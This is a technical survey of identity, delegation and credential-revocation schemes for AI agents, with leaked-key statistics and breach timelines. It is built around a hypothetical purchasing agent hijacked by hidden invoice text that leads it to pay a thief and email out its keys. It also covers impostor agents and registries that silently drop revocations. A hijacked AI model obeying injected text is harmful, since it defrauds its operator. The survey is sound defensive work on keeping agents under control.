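The software gives the least information about a particular agent. Otsuka and colleagues note that two deployments of one model have the same identity at this level even if they behave differently. A model card, the usual document describing a model, also gives no cryptographic proof that an agent runs that model.

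*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a running copy of an agent an "agent instance", which consists of the model together with one user's interaction history, tools and memory. The paper compares an instance to a process on a computer, which has its own number so that the operating system can stop it without stopping other processes of the same program. An instance may have no hardware of its own, since a model provider can process requests from many instances together on one chip.

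A single token can contain several of these identities. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, gives an example token for an email assistant. The token identifies the running copy of the assistant, the model and its version, OpenAI as the provider, and the user who delegated the work. It also lists what the assistant may do and expires after 24 hours.

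Revocation depends mainly on identifying the running copy, because the operator wants to stop the hijacked agent while keeping the others working. User accounts aren't enough for this. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an earlier paper Chan worked on, notes that accounts distinguish between different users' systems but not between two agents with the same user. The operator also needs to know which credentials the running copy holds. If the purchasing agent has its own certificate but shares its file-storage key with ten other agents, revoking the certificate won't cut off its access to the stored files.

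The other identities matter in particular situations. If the purchasing agent has passed permissions to helpers, the operator needs to know whose authority each helper is using before it can decide which helpers to stop. If a supplier notices the hijack before the company does, the supplier needs to know who the operator is. Checking the operator also supports Premise 4, because an intruder who can register a new agent without this check can replace a revoked identity in seconds. The software's identity matters when a flaw affects every copy of a program.

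### Three tokens for one delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* builds on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. OpenID Connect adds to OAuth a way for a service to learn who the user is, from a company called an OpenID provider. The proposal uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token contains information about the person. The OpenID provider signs it, as it does for an ordinary login.
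- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It contains a unique identifier and can also list the agent's capabilities and limitations. The agent's owner controls its keys.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

For the purchasing agent, the office manager would sign in to the OpenID provider, register the agent there and sign a delegation token with its permissions. A supplier's ordering service could then check the signatures and confirm that the delegation token refers to this manager and this agent. Another agent couldn't use the delegation token with its own agent-ID token, because the delegation token would refer to a different agent. An impostor that had copied all three tokens might still succeed unless the service also required proof that the sender holds the agent's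 private key.

The delegation token can carry an expiry date or the address of a revocation service. The manager can therefore withdraw one delegation without removing the agent. If she has given an assistant separate credentials for her work and private affairs, she can revoke one set and keep the other. But as with OAuth tokens, a revocation has no effect at a service that doesn't check for it.

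### A responsible person and a certificate

Chan and colleagues look at identity from the point of view of the people and companies that deal with an agent. They compare their proposals to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. Three of the proposals concern identity:

- **Identity binding** confirms who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to its owner.
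- **Certification** lets a user, operator or outside auditor make claims about an agent that others can verify, for example which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it.
- **An agent ID** is a unique identifier for a running copy, to which others can attach certificates and a responsible person.

Anyone could check an agent's ID and certificates before dealing with it. The ID would need cryptographic protection against forgery, but Chan and colleagues leave open much of how this would work, including how to verify that a certificate belongs to the copy of the agent presenting it and when to revoke a certificate. They note that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated as the agent keeps running. For example, a certificate issued on Monday would be weak evidence about a purchasing agent that has since read two hundred invoices.

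An agent ID could help investigators link helper agents to the agent that created them and see when one agent had harmed several services. An OAuth token can't do this because it belongs to one service, and IP addresses are unreliable because they can change or be shared by several users.

Chan and colleagues also suggest giving agents their own channel to a service, separate from the one people use. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the agents' channel and leave the one for people open. This would stop the purchasing agent even if nobody had identified it, but it would also stop every honest agent using the channel.

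### A central registry

Many early proposals for agent identity remained on paper. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system in which agents register with a central service called the Provider. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to contact a supplier's ordering agent:

1. The office manager registers with the Provider, which uses an outside service to confirm that she is a real person. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for public keys, has already signed a certificate for hers.
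2. She registers the purchasing agent and signs its name, device, network address and public keys. The Provider checks these and adds its own signature.
3. The supplier has registered its ordering agent in the same way. It has also deposited a stock of one-time keys, and a contact policy that states which agents may approach the ordering agent and how many keys each can get.
4. The purchasing agent asks the Provider for access. If the policy allows it, the Provider hands over one key.
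5. The two agents check each other's certificates, and the ordering agent checks the Provider's signature on the purchasing agent's entry. It then issues a token with an expiry date and a maximum number of requests.
6. The ordering agent checks the token at every request, without contacting the Provider.

These limits also restrict a hijacked agent. If the policy allows 15 keys and each token allows 10 requests, the purchasing agent can send the ordering agent at most 150 requests before the supplier has to grant more.

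The manager can deactivate her own agent at the Provider, and the supplier can block it in the ordering agent's contact policy. Neither can deactivate the other's agent. Syros and colleagues state that deactivation also makes existing tokens unusable. However, the checks they describe in step 6 cover only the token's recipient, expiry date and request limit, so an agent that already has a token may be able to keep using it until it expires or reaches its request limit.

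SAGA blocked seven of the eight kinds of attack tried against it, including the use of expired tokens, the use of another agent's tokens and an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token and could use it until the token reached one of its limits. With agents on different continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, a delay too small to justify leaving out such checks.

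These protections all depend on the Provider, though. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what an attacker could do after taking over parts of it. The attacker could skip the check that a new user is a real person, which would let untraceable agents in. The attacker could also silently discard a request to revoke an agent, so the manager might believe she had deactivated her agent while it kept working.

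One remedy is to have many servers agree on every decision, so that a few dishonest ones can't change the result. With this remedy, the system could process about 1% as many common requests as before. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserved about 95% of the original number, and having trusted agents send the Provider test requests preserved about 85%, but these two methods detect most misconduct instead of preventing it. Laws and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid that requires agreement among servers only for agents with the most privileges. A company with one purchasing agent could use a simple version of the test requests by checking, after deactivating the agent, that it can no longer get a key.

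### Standards in 2026

The OpenID Foundation's paper, which South edited, compares such proposals with the standards that companies already have. South finds that OAuth and related standards work well when one organisation controls the agent, the tools and the accounts, but that difficulties begin when agents work across organisations. For example, SPIFFE can confirm which program is running because the company operating it controls the machine, but a supplier can't inspect that machine and has to trust what the company reports.

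South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from de-provisioning the agent, which removes its identity. An agent that has lost only its current tokens may still have a registration it can use to get new ones. To de-provision an agent, the operator deletes it at the company's identity provider, which also ends its credentials. The identity provider then notifies every outside service, and each removes the agent from its access lists. Someone also has to take over or close anything the agent owned. A draft extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove employees' accounts, would let them do the same for agents.

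Standards bodies have only begun to turn such ideas into guidance. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision. Otsuka and colleagues found that the draft had five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation, so it left open who should sign and who should check an agent's identity, and how to withdraw it.

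*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST then published a summary of them and began to release material and collect comments continuously. In August, a NIST post based on the responses argued that many of the problems had troubled identity systems for decades and that developers should build on existing standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The US government also lacks a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own agents, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

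### Connecting to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) at first had no authentication, but its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1. An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, now checks the agent's access token, and the operator can revoke the token at the issuer.

How much the token reveals about an agent depends on how the agent was registered. With dynamic client registration, any program can register itself and get a client identifier. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company. If a server blocks one, the same program can register again.

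One proposed alternative is to identify a program by a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. The server fetches the description over an encrypted connection, which confirms that it comes from the developer's website. An intruder can't obtain an identifier of this kind without controlling a website, and the server can block an address that has caused trouble. But the address identifies the software rather than each running copy. If thousands of people use the same desktop program, blocking its address to stop one hijacked copy would block every other copy too.

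The MCP server also needs its own credentials for the service behind it, such as a customer database. South found no standard way to handle these. An operator who revokes the agent's token for the MCP server therefore has to check separately whether the server still holds a token for the database.

Progress on these points has been partial. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues still judged that MCP leaves out identity by design. Zhou and Zhang describe MCP and A2A as covering only coarse scopes and the authentication of the two endpoints.

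### Signed requests to websites

Some agents use websites through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. They don't need an OAuth token to do this, and the website can hardly distinguish them from their users. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives such agents a way to identify themselves:

1. The company that runs the agent platform creates a key pair and publishes the public key.
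2. Its software adds a signature to each request that an agent sends.
3. The website, or a security company that filters its traffic, checks the signature with the public key.
4. The website decides whether to admit the agent.

Unlike an internet address, the signature still identifies the platform when the agent moves to another machine. South lists the security company Cloudflare and the platform companies Browserbase and Vercel among the signature's supporters. A website can stop accepting the signature by blocking the key, and a platform can replace a stolen key.

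The signature identifies the platform responsible for a request, but not which customer's agent sent it or whether that customer approved it. A website that receives a fraudulent order from one agent can block the whole platform or ask the platform to find and stop that agent. Asking the platform keeps honest customers connected, but how quickly the agent is stopped depends on the platform's staff and records.

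### Identifiers without a central issuer

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which their owners create from a public key without needing a company to issue them. Each DID leads to a document that lists its owner's public keys and contact addresses. An agent proves that a DID belongs to it by signing a message with the matching private key, and the recipient checks the signature against the public keys in the document. Other parties can add verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent. A shared registry, usually a blockchain, stores the documents and records which credentials their issuers have revoked.

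Ramil and colleagues think central registrars are a poor fit for agents, because people can copy and retire agents very quickly across platforms that don't trust each other. But in their threat model, attackers can also register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, so revoking one decentralized identifier (DID) achieves little if a service accepts any new one.

The proposal therefore also requires a time-limited delegation from a responsible person, a fingerprint of the model and a record of how the agent usually behaves. A new identifier would be of little use to an intruder without such a delegation. The operator should also keep the key that controls the registry entry outside the agent, or the intruder could change the entry first.

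The schemes differ in how much each withdrawal stops:

| Withdrawal | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a delegation token | One agent's authority from one person | Other delegations to the same agent |
| Deactivating an agent in SAGA | New contacts by the agent and any copies with its keys | Possibly tokens it already holds |
| Blocking an MCP program's web address | Every copy of the program at that server | The same program at other servers |
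| Blocking a platform's key under Web Bot Auth | All the platform's signed requests to that website | Unsigned requests, if the website admits them |
| Revoking a DID credential | Access that requires this credential | New identifiers, wherever services accept them |

### Hijacked agents, copies and impostors

Suppose the purchasing agent reads the white text at 9:14, after passing every identity check. Its software, running copy, operator and delegation have not changed, so all the schemes would still accept its requests. The schemes help after the hijacking. If the mail provider has recorded the agent under the agent's own identity, it can find every message the agent sent after 9:14, and the operator can revoke that copy alone. South also recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows, because nobody can guarantee that a revocation will take effect everywhere in time. SAGA's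 tokens have such a limit.

If a company runs a thousand copies of a support agent on one key and an intruder takes over one of them, the service can't distinguish the copies by their credentials. Revoking the key would also stop the 999 healthy copies, but leaving it active would let the intruder continue. The operator may spend an hour looking for the hijacked copy, which delays cutting off the intruder. If each copy had its own certificate, the operator could revoke one immediately and lose only 0.1% of its capacity. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends giving each running copy its own identity.

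When an intruder makes copies of an agent, one advantage of a shared identity is that restrictions on the original also apply to the copies. In SAGA, an agent can't register a copy of itself, because registration requires a person. The copies have to use their parent's keys, and they share its request limits and are deactivated along with it. Otsuka and colleagues caution that nobody can ensure that an identity belongs to only one copy without tying it to particular hardware, since software and model weights are easy to duplicate.

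An impostor might also enter a chain of delegation. For example, a program could claim to be the payment agent and ask the purchasing agent for permission to pay invoice 4471. If the purchasing agent relies on the name alone, it might hand over the permission. With token exchange, the issuer would first require proof of the payment agent's identity. In one of the SAGA tests, an attacker presented a genuine agent's public information and the Provider's signature on it. The other agents rejected the attacker because the signature didn't match the attacker's keys. The attacker would have passed if it had also stolen the genuine agent's private keys.

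Long chains are harder to check because the last service has to verify every step back to the original user, although it may know only the agent that contacted it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for doing this. Some impostors also don't need to forge anything. An agent's name in SAGA starts with its user's email address, so a fraudster could register under an address that differs from a supplier's by one letter. All the signatures would be valid, and a hurried employee might add the agent to a contact policy. Signatures help only if someone has confirmed that the address belongs to the supplier.

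An agent that declares no identity avoids all these checks, and a criminal has no reason to sign requests with a traceable key. Services can look for signs of automation instead. They can use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, but Chan and colleagues call these unreliable. They can also look for unusually fast visitors, but an agent can slow down. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restricting unknown agents, for example to read-only access.

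The operator can still stop an undeclared agent from using the company's accounts, because those accounts require credentials whether or not the service knows it is dealing with an agent. But it is hard to find out which credentials the agent used. If the agent worked in a browser where the office manager was signed in, the operator may have to end all her sessions.

### What hardware attestation adds

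Attestation is evidence from a machine about the software running on it. For an agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent's developer signs a manifest, a list of the approved program and model versions with their hashes.
2. When the agent starts, a protected part of the hardware computes the hashes of what has actually been loaded.
3. The hardware signs the result with a key that never leaves it. It includes a fresh number from the checker, so nobody can reuse an old result.
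4. The issuer compares the result with the manifest and grants credentials only if they match.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signed manifests and runtime checks for agents that need higher assurance, and keys stored in protected hardware for the riskiest agents. If the evidence is missing or wrong, the agent loses access to high-impact actions and the system starts a revocation.

This detects an attacker who replaces the approved model but leaves the agent's credentials in place. It also makes an identity harder to duplicate, because a copy on another machine lacks the hardware key. It gives an outside service evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the operator's claims, which SPIFFE alone can't provide across organisations.

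Like SPIRE's checks, attestation doesn't detect prompt injection, because the white text in the invoice changes neither the program nor the model. A manifest can include the operator's standing instructions, but not invoices that haven't arrived yet. If the agent recorded a hash of every document it read, an investigator could later prove that it had read the fraudulent invoice, but the hash wouldn't reveal that the invoice contained an instruction.

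Many agents run on one company's server but send their text to a model at another company. Hardware in the server can attest only to the program that calls the model, so the model's provider would have to supply its own evidence about the model.

Two proposals try to avoid special hardware. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines a biometric check of the operator with a cryptographic proof that a particular program did the work. A prototype exists, but even a perfect proof would show only that the approved program ran, which is equally true when the agent has been hijacked. Ramil and colleagues leave out trusted hardware so that their system can run on more machines. To detect a replaced model, their system compares an agent's behaviour over time with its record. This comparison might also catch a hijack that changes the agent's habits, but probably not one fraudulent payment among forty ordinary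 ones.

### Privacy

An identity that lets investigators trace an agent also lets others track its user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* acknowledges that an OpenID provider such as Google could see which services an agent uses and build a detailed profile of the user. Chan and colleagues worry about the effect on whistleblowers and others who need anonymity. They add that criminals could use leaked records to find the most valuable agents and the websites in which to plant instructions.

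One reply is that an agent can be traceable without being publicly identified. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An agent could also use a different pseudonym at each service, or prove a single fact, for example that a real person is responsible for it.

These answers work fairly well for revocation, because a service needs only a stable label for the running copy and somewhere to report a problem, not anyone's name. But separate pseudonyms make it harder to cut an agent off everywhere, since a supplier and a bank can't tell that they are dealing with the same agent. Only the party that issued the pseudonyms can connect them, so the operator depends on that party to pass on the revocation quickly.

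### Gatekeeping by large firms

If websites admit only agents with a recognised signature, the companies that decide which signatures to recognise gain power over everyone else. South foresees a two-tiered web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. A few security companies filter traffic for many websites, so a small developer whose agent they don't recognise could lose access to all those sites at once. Microsoft, Okta and other firms also sell their own identity systems for agents, but so far these systems are only partly compatible.

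Defenders of signed requests reply that websites already block bots aggressively and will block honest agents too if those agents can't identify themselves. Open standards would let an operator change providers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests that model companies could act as OpenID providers, and that organisations running their own agents could use their own identity systems. Decentralised identifiers go further by removing the central issuer.

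Gatekeepers remain even without an issuer, however. A bank that receives an unfamiliar DID still has to decide whose statements about it to believe, and will probably prefer those of well-known companies. These companies may not deserve that trust. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

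The power to withdraw an identity makes this objection more serious. If a provider of agent identities mistakenly withdraws the one used by a small company's purchasing agent, the company can't pay suppliers until someone corrects the error. Providers should therefore have to explain a withdrawal and offer a fast appeal, even if they suspend the agent first.

### Services that accept anonymous agents

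Another objection is that identity requirements will burden honest operators while intruders use services that don't have them. Some services will always accept anonymous agents, and there is little reason to refuse agents that only read public web pages.

But a bank that requires identification protects its own customers even if other websites don't require it. South accepts that some interactions need no authentication, but recommends that high-security services never allow anonymous access. Many platforms also have commercial reasons to know who is responsible for an account. Chan and colleagues cite the case of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

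Anonymous services weaken Premise 4, because an intruder that has lost the purchasing agent needs only one email provider and one provider of computing power that don't check their customers' identities, and some way to pay them. These services don't prevent the company from revoking its own agent's credentials, since the intruder can't use the company's mailbox or card token at a service that has never issued or accepted them.

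## Keeping track of machine credentials

After a service identifies a hijacked agent and tells the operator, the operator must still revoke every credential the agent holds, and it can revoke only the ones it can find. This is the part of Premise 3 that depends most on bookkeeping. If an operator has a 95% chance of finding each credential, independently of the others, it has a 77% chance of finding all five of the purchasing agent's credentials. For an agent with fifty credentials, the chance of finding them all is 8%.

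### A cycle for non-human identities

A non-human identity is an account that belongs to software, such as a service account, an application or an agent. When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually tells someone to close her accounts. Nothing similar happens when a company stops using a program, so it needs a routine:

1. Register: the company lists the agent and each of its credentials on the day it creates them.
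2. Assign an owner: a named person takes responsibility for the agent and may end its access without asking anyone else.
3. Grant: the owner approves each permission, and notes the reason for it and an end date.
4. Review: every few months, the owner checks which permissions the agent still needs and removes the rest.
5. Rotate: the company replaces each long-lived key on a schedule and ends the old one.
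6. Retire: when the agent's job ends, the company revokes its credentials and deletes its account.

Rotation seems to go wrong often. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, among the problems the company's software for managing non-human identities flagged for customers, 60.4% were keys past their planned replacement date and another 15.6% were duplicated keys. An agent that gets short-lived credentials from its platform has no stored key to rotate, but it still needs an owner and someone to retire it.

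### What to record for the purchasing agent

The person who responds to a hijack may not be the one who set up the agent, so the register has to record where to revoke each credential and what will break when that happens.

| Credential | Where copies may be | Where to end it | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | The agent's token store, next to the refresh token | The issuer's page of approvals | Other programs that rely on the same approval |
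| File-storage key | The agent's settings, their backups, and any program that shares the key | The storage provider's key page | Every program that uses the key |
| Cloud role | Temporary keys on the agent's machine | The cloud provider's permissions page | The monthly forecasting job |
| Model-service key | The agent's settings and their backups | The model provider's key page | Other agents that share the key |
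| Card token | The agent's settings and the payment software | The payment service | All supplier payments made with the token |

Each entry also needs the credential's scope, its expiry date, and the owner's name and telephone number. A telephone number is better than an email address because an intruder with access to the company's email could read and delete an alert sent there.

The register should identify each credential without containing its secret, so that someone who steals the register can't use the credentials. Amazon's cloud keys, for example, consist of an access key ID and a secret key, and the operator can use the ID to find which key to revoke.

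The last item to record is a way to check that the credential has stopped working. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested keys found on websites by sending harmless requests, such as one to Amazon that returns only the account's identifier. After revoking a key, an operator can send the same request with it and should get an error.

### Leaked keys in public code

Much of the evidence on how companies manage machine credentials comes from keys that programmers published by mistake. Every year GitGuardian scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new keys, passwords and similar credentials, 34% more than in 2024.

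GitGuardian's software recognises many keys by their format, since issuers often begin them with a fixed prefix. For passwords and other strings without a standard format, it also uses machine learning to judge the context. Only its detectors that are prone to false alarms require proof that a secret was valid when it first appeared. The total therefore includes many apparent credentials that nobody has confirmed as working.

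Such totals also depend heavily on the counting rules. GitHub reported 39 million leaks for 2024, while GitGuardian counts 21 million for the same year. Leaks grew in 2025 mainly because there was more code. Public commits rose by 43%, faster than leaks did, so the average commit was slightly less likely to contain a secret than the year before.

Agents contribute to the problem in two ways. Some write code that contains keys. Over 2025, commits that programmers made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, although the rates had converged by December. Agents also need keys to reach their tools. Popular setup guides tell developers to paste these keys into configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, which list an agent's tools and how to log in to them, and some developers then publish the files along with their code. GitGuardian found 24,008 different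 secrets in public files of this kind and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked at the time.

GitGuardian also tests old finds again. GitGuardian gives these results for keys that it had confirmed as working in each year:

| Year of the find | Still working when retested |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The small differences between the groups suggest that owners who replace a leaked key mostly do so within about a year, and that the rest rarely get round to it. The history of the 2022 group also suggests this. Nearly 70% of its keys still worked in January 2025, and only about one in twelve of those had stopped working by the retest in January 2026. At that pace, half of the remaining keys would still work in the early 2030s.

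### What the figures leave out

Keys also leak outside public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and 28% of the incidents it recorded came entirely from places such as chat messages and support tickets. It cannot test many kinds of credential, including 46% of those it rates as critical, so some of the 21,891 agent-tool secrets it didn't confirm may work.

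The 64% figure could be too high for leaked keys in general. If an issuer revokes a key within seconds of its publication, GitGuardian may test it too late to include it in the group of valid keys.

A working key may also give access to little of value. GitGuardian's risk model rates about 10% of valid secrets as low-impact, for example because they open only a test system. GitGuardian's *Why exposed secrets stay valid* describes the long-lived keys for databases, clouds and other essential services as genuine production keys. But the company sells secret detection, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, and its figures for agent tools suggest a larger low-impact share. About a third of the confirmed keys in those figures were for three services that search or fetch web pages (Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search). A thief could run up a bill with such a key, but probably couldn't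 read the owner's files. Another 14% were logins for PostgreSQL databases, which can give access to a company's own data.

### What owners did after a warning

Demir and colleagues, who work at three universities, provide evidence from outside the industry. In September 2025, they examined about 10 million websites as a browser would load them and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for 12 months on average.

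The 119 GitHub tokens among these keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. Some tokens opened nothing, while one opened 3,496 repositories.

The researchers then emailed the owners to suggest that they remove and revoke the keys, and checked daily for two weeks and again after six months.

| | Before the warning | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
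| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks, owners had removed half of the exposures but revoked only 26% of the keys. Removing a key from a page doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it from using it, and archived versions of the page may still contain it. Some keys later reappeared, which Demir and colleagues attribute to accidental republication.

An email from a stranger is less alarming than seeing one's own agent pay a thief, so these figures don't measure how fast an operator could act in an emergency. But they show that detection alone achieves little, since 56% of the keys still worked after almost six months.

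### What operators say they can do

Several surveys have asked companies whether they can list their agents, name an owner for each and shut one off. The Cloud Security Alliance conducted four of them, all funded by companies that sell security products for agents. Aembit paid for and helped write the survey reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), and Token Security did the same for the one in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Strata Identity commissioned another in September and October 2025, and Claw Times (2026) describes the fourth, which Zenity funded. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells AI courses and qualifications, ran its own poll.

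| Subject of the question | Answer | Respondents and sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the organisation keeps a real-time registry of its agents | 21% do | IT and security staff; Strata |
| Whether it discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% did | 418 IT and security staff; Token Security |
| What share of its agents have a defined owner | 15% said more than three-quarters | 445 IT and security staff; Zenity |
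| How confident it is that it could rapidly revoke the access of an agent that behaved unexpectedly or maliciously | 29% very, 35% moderately | 228 IT and security staff; Aembit |
| How quickly it could halt an AI system because of a security incident | 56% didn't know, 32% said within an hour | Over 3,400 people in auditing, security and related work; ISACA |

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents also reported high visibility into their agents. This figure and the 82% can both be true, since a company that searches carefully will find agents it had missed. But 41% had found missed agents several times, which should make them less confident that their current list is complete.

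All these answers are self-reported, and none of the surveys tested whether, or how quickly, respondents could revoke an agent's access. The closest evidence of tested ability comes from ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, where 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down AI systems and tested it regularly. That is much lower than the 64% in Baron's survey who were at least moderately confident, but the surveys had different respondents and ISACA asked about AI systems in general.

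Other answers in Baron's survey give reasons to doubt that confidence. A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials were rotated, and 43% said that agents used shared service accounts, where revoking one agent's access can stop other programs too. Seven percent had no clear way to revoke an agent's access.

A small company could get better evidence about itself in a morning. It could start a test copy of the purchasing agent, give it five credentials of its own, and ask a colleague who has never seen the agent to revoke them using the register. It could then time how long it takes for all five to stop working.

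### Why teams leave exposed keys alive

Often nobody knows what depends on a key. GitGuardian describes keys copied into build systems, several code repositories and packaged software. It also analysed data that malicious software had collected from 6,943 machines, and found each working secret in an average of about eight places on the same machine. An engineer who replaces a key in one place may break software that reads it from the others.

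The fear of an outage is reasonable. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) cites a 14-hour failure of Microsoft's cloud in 2021 caused by an error in rotating a secret. An engineer who revokes a key can also expect blame if it causes an outage, whereas a theft may never happen or may happen years later. GitGuardian observes that many teams therefore do nothing.

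Routine rotation can be fairly safe where an issuer allows two keys at once. The company creates a second key, moves its programs over one by one, and revokes the old key once the log shows no more requests made with it. The log has to cover a long enough period to include infrequent uses. If the monthly cost forecast saves its results with the file-storage key, a week without requests doesn't show that the key is unused. During a hijack the company can't wait a month, so it needs to have listed the programs that depend on the key beforehand.

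The problem is worse when nobody is responsible for a credential. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) reports that some developers didn't feel responsible for leaks and blamed other teams, managers or clients. It also reports that developers lacked guidance on what to do after a leak. In Baron's survey, 9% of respondents said nobody clearly owned decisions about how agents log in and what they can access. One company told Demir and colleagues that a former developer had exposed its credentials, and that its current platform was built on a copy of his code.

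Some owners also believe that a key is harmless. Nine replies to Demir and colleagues called the exposed keys safe because they were public or read-only, but several recipients were wrong about what their keys allowed. The developer of radio-transmitter software used in drones and toys first said that his token could only read public code, but then checked, found that it had full access, and revoked it. A record of each key's scope would have immediately shown what it allowed.

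### Automatic revocation

The issuer of a credential can revoke it if the owner doesn't act. GitGuardian and Google once traced leaked private keys to the website certificates that used them and sent more than 4,000 warnings to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which revoked all the certificates.

GitHub has turned this into a routine, which GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* describes:

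1. An issuer joins the programme and tells GitHub what its keys look like.
2. GitHub scans public repositories and public packages on npm, a large collection of shared JavaScript software.
3. When it finds a match, it sends the issuer a signed alert.
4. The issuer checks whether the key is genuine.
5. The issuer decides whether to revoke the key, replace it or contact the customer.

The result depends on the issuer's choice in step 5. Authress, which provides login services, automatically revokes the key and leaves a message in the customer's log, according to GitHub (2023). Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, joined in 2026 but leaves its customers to revoke the key. Automatic revocation is much faster and works even if the key has no owner. But the issuer can't see which of the customer's programs need the key, so revoking it may cause the outage the customer feared.

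Differences between issuers may partly explain what happened after Demir and colleagues sent their warnings. Within two weeks, 55% of the Amazon keys had stopped working, but only one key for the messaging service Telegram and one for the link-shortening service Bitly had.

GitHub can also block a recognised key before a programmer publishes it. Both methods work only for formats that GitHub knows, and GitGuardian says that protection lags behind when a new AI provider appears. It found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek in 2025. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) shows that the company was still adding issuers and key types in July. About 45% of the secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025 had no format that tied them to a particular service, so a scanner couldn't identify which issuer to alert.

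Scanning repositories also misses keys that enter a website only when software bundles the site's final files. Demir and colleagues found 62% of the exposures in JavaScript files inside these bundles. One developer told them he had scrambled his keys to keep scanning tools from flagging them.

The main limit of scanning as a defence against hijacked agents is that a stolen key may never appear in public. If the purchasing agent emails its file-storage key to an intruder, GitHub has nothing to scan and the storage provider gets no alert. The company has to notice the theft and revoke the key itself.

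## Breaches that began with leaked machine credentials

Several victims and investigators have published timelines of real breaches, which give some idea of how long it takes to notice and revoke a stolen credential. All of them can be measured the same way, from the leak through the first abuse, the detection and the revocation to the point when nothing the intruder obtained still works. In most of these cases, that point came later than the victim first thought.

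The intruders mostly copied credentials instead of giving orders to a running agent. These breaches are still relevant to hijacked agents, because a copied token works the same way whether it came from an agent's settings or a developer's laptop.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers on companies' websites. According to Okta, which sells login systems, each company that used Drift gave it OAuth tokens for the Salesforce account where the company kept its customer records. Some companies also connected their Google mail. Salesloft therefore held tokens for hundreds of companies.

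Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The first known abuse came on 8 August. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the intruders exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts until at least 18 August. Wiz notes that they also opened a small number of Google mailboxes on 9 August. Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect.

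The intruder had therefore been using the tokens for 12 days when Salesloft revoked them. McDermott says when the break-in happened but not when the tokens were stolen, so it is less certain how long the intruder had held them. If the intruder copied them while it was in the development platform, it had them for at least seven weeks before the revocation, and perhaps for more than five months.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, so token expiry didn't shorten the intruder's access. Holder-bound tokens would have been useless to the intruder if Salesloft had kept the matching private keys out of the intruder's reach. Narrower scopes would probably have helped too, since a chat agent that records potential customers has little need to export a company's support cases.

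Individual customers found the breach hard to detect because each could see only that an approved application was reading its records, which is what the application was for. Salesforce and Salesloft were better placed to notice that the same application had started exporting data from many accounts at once.

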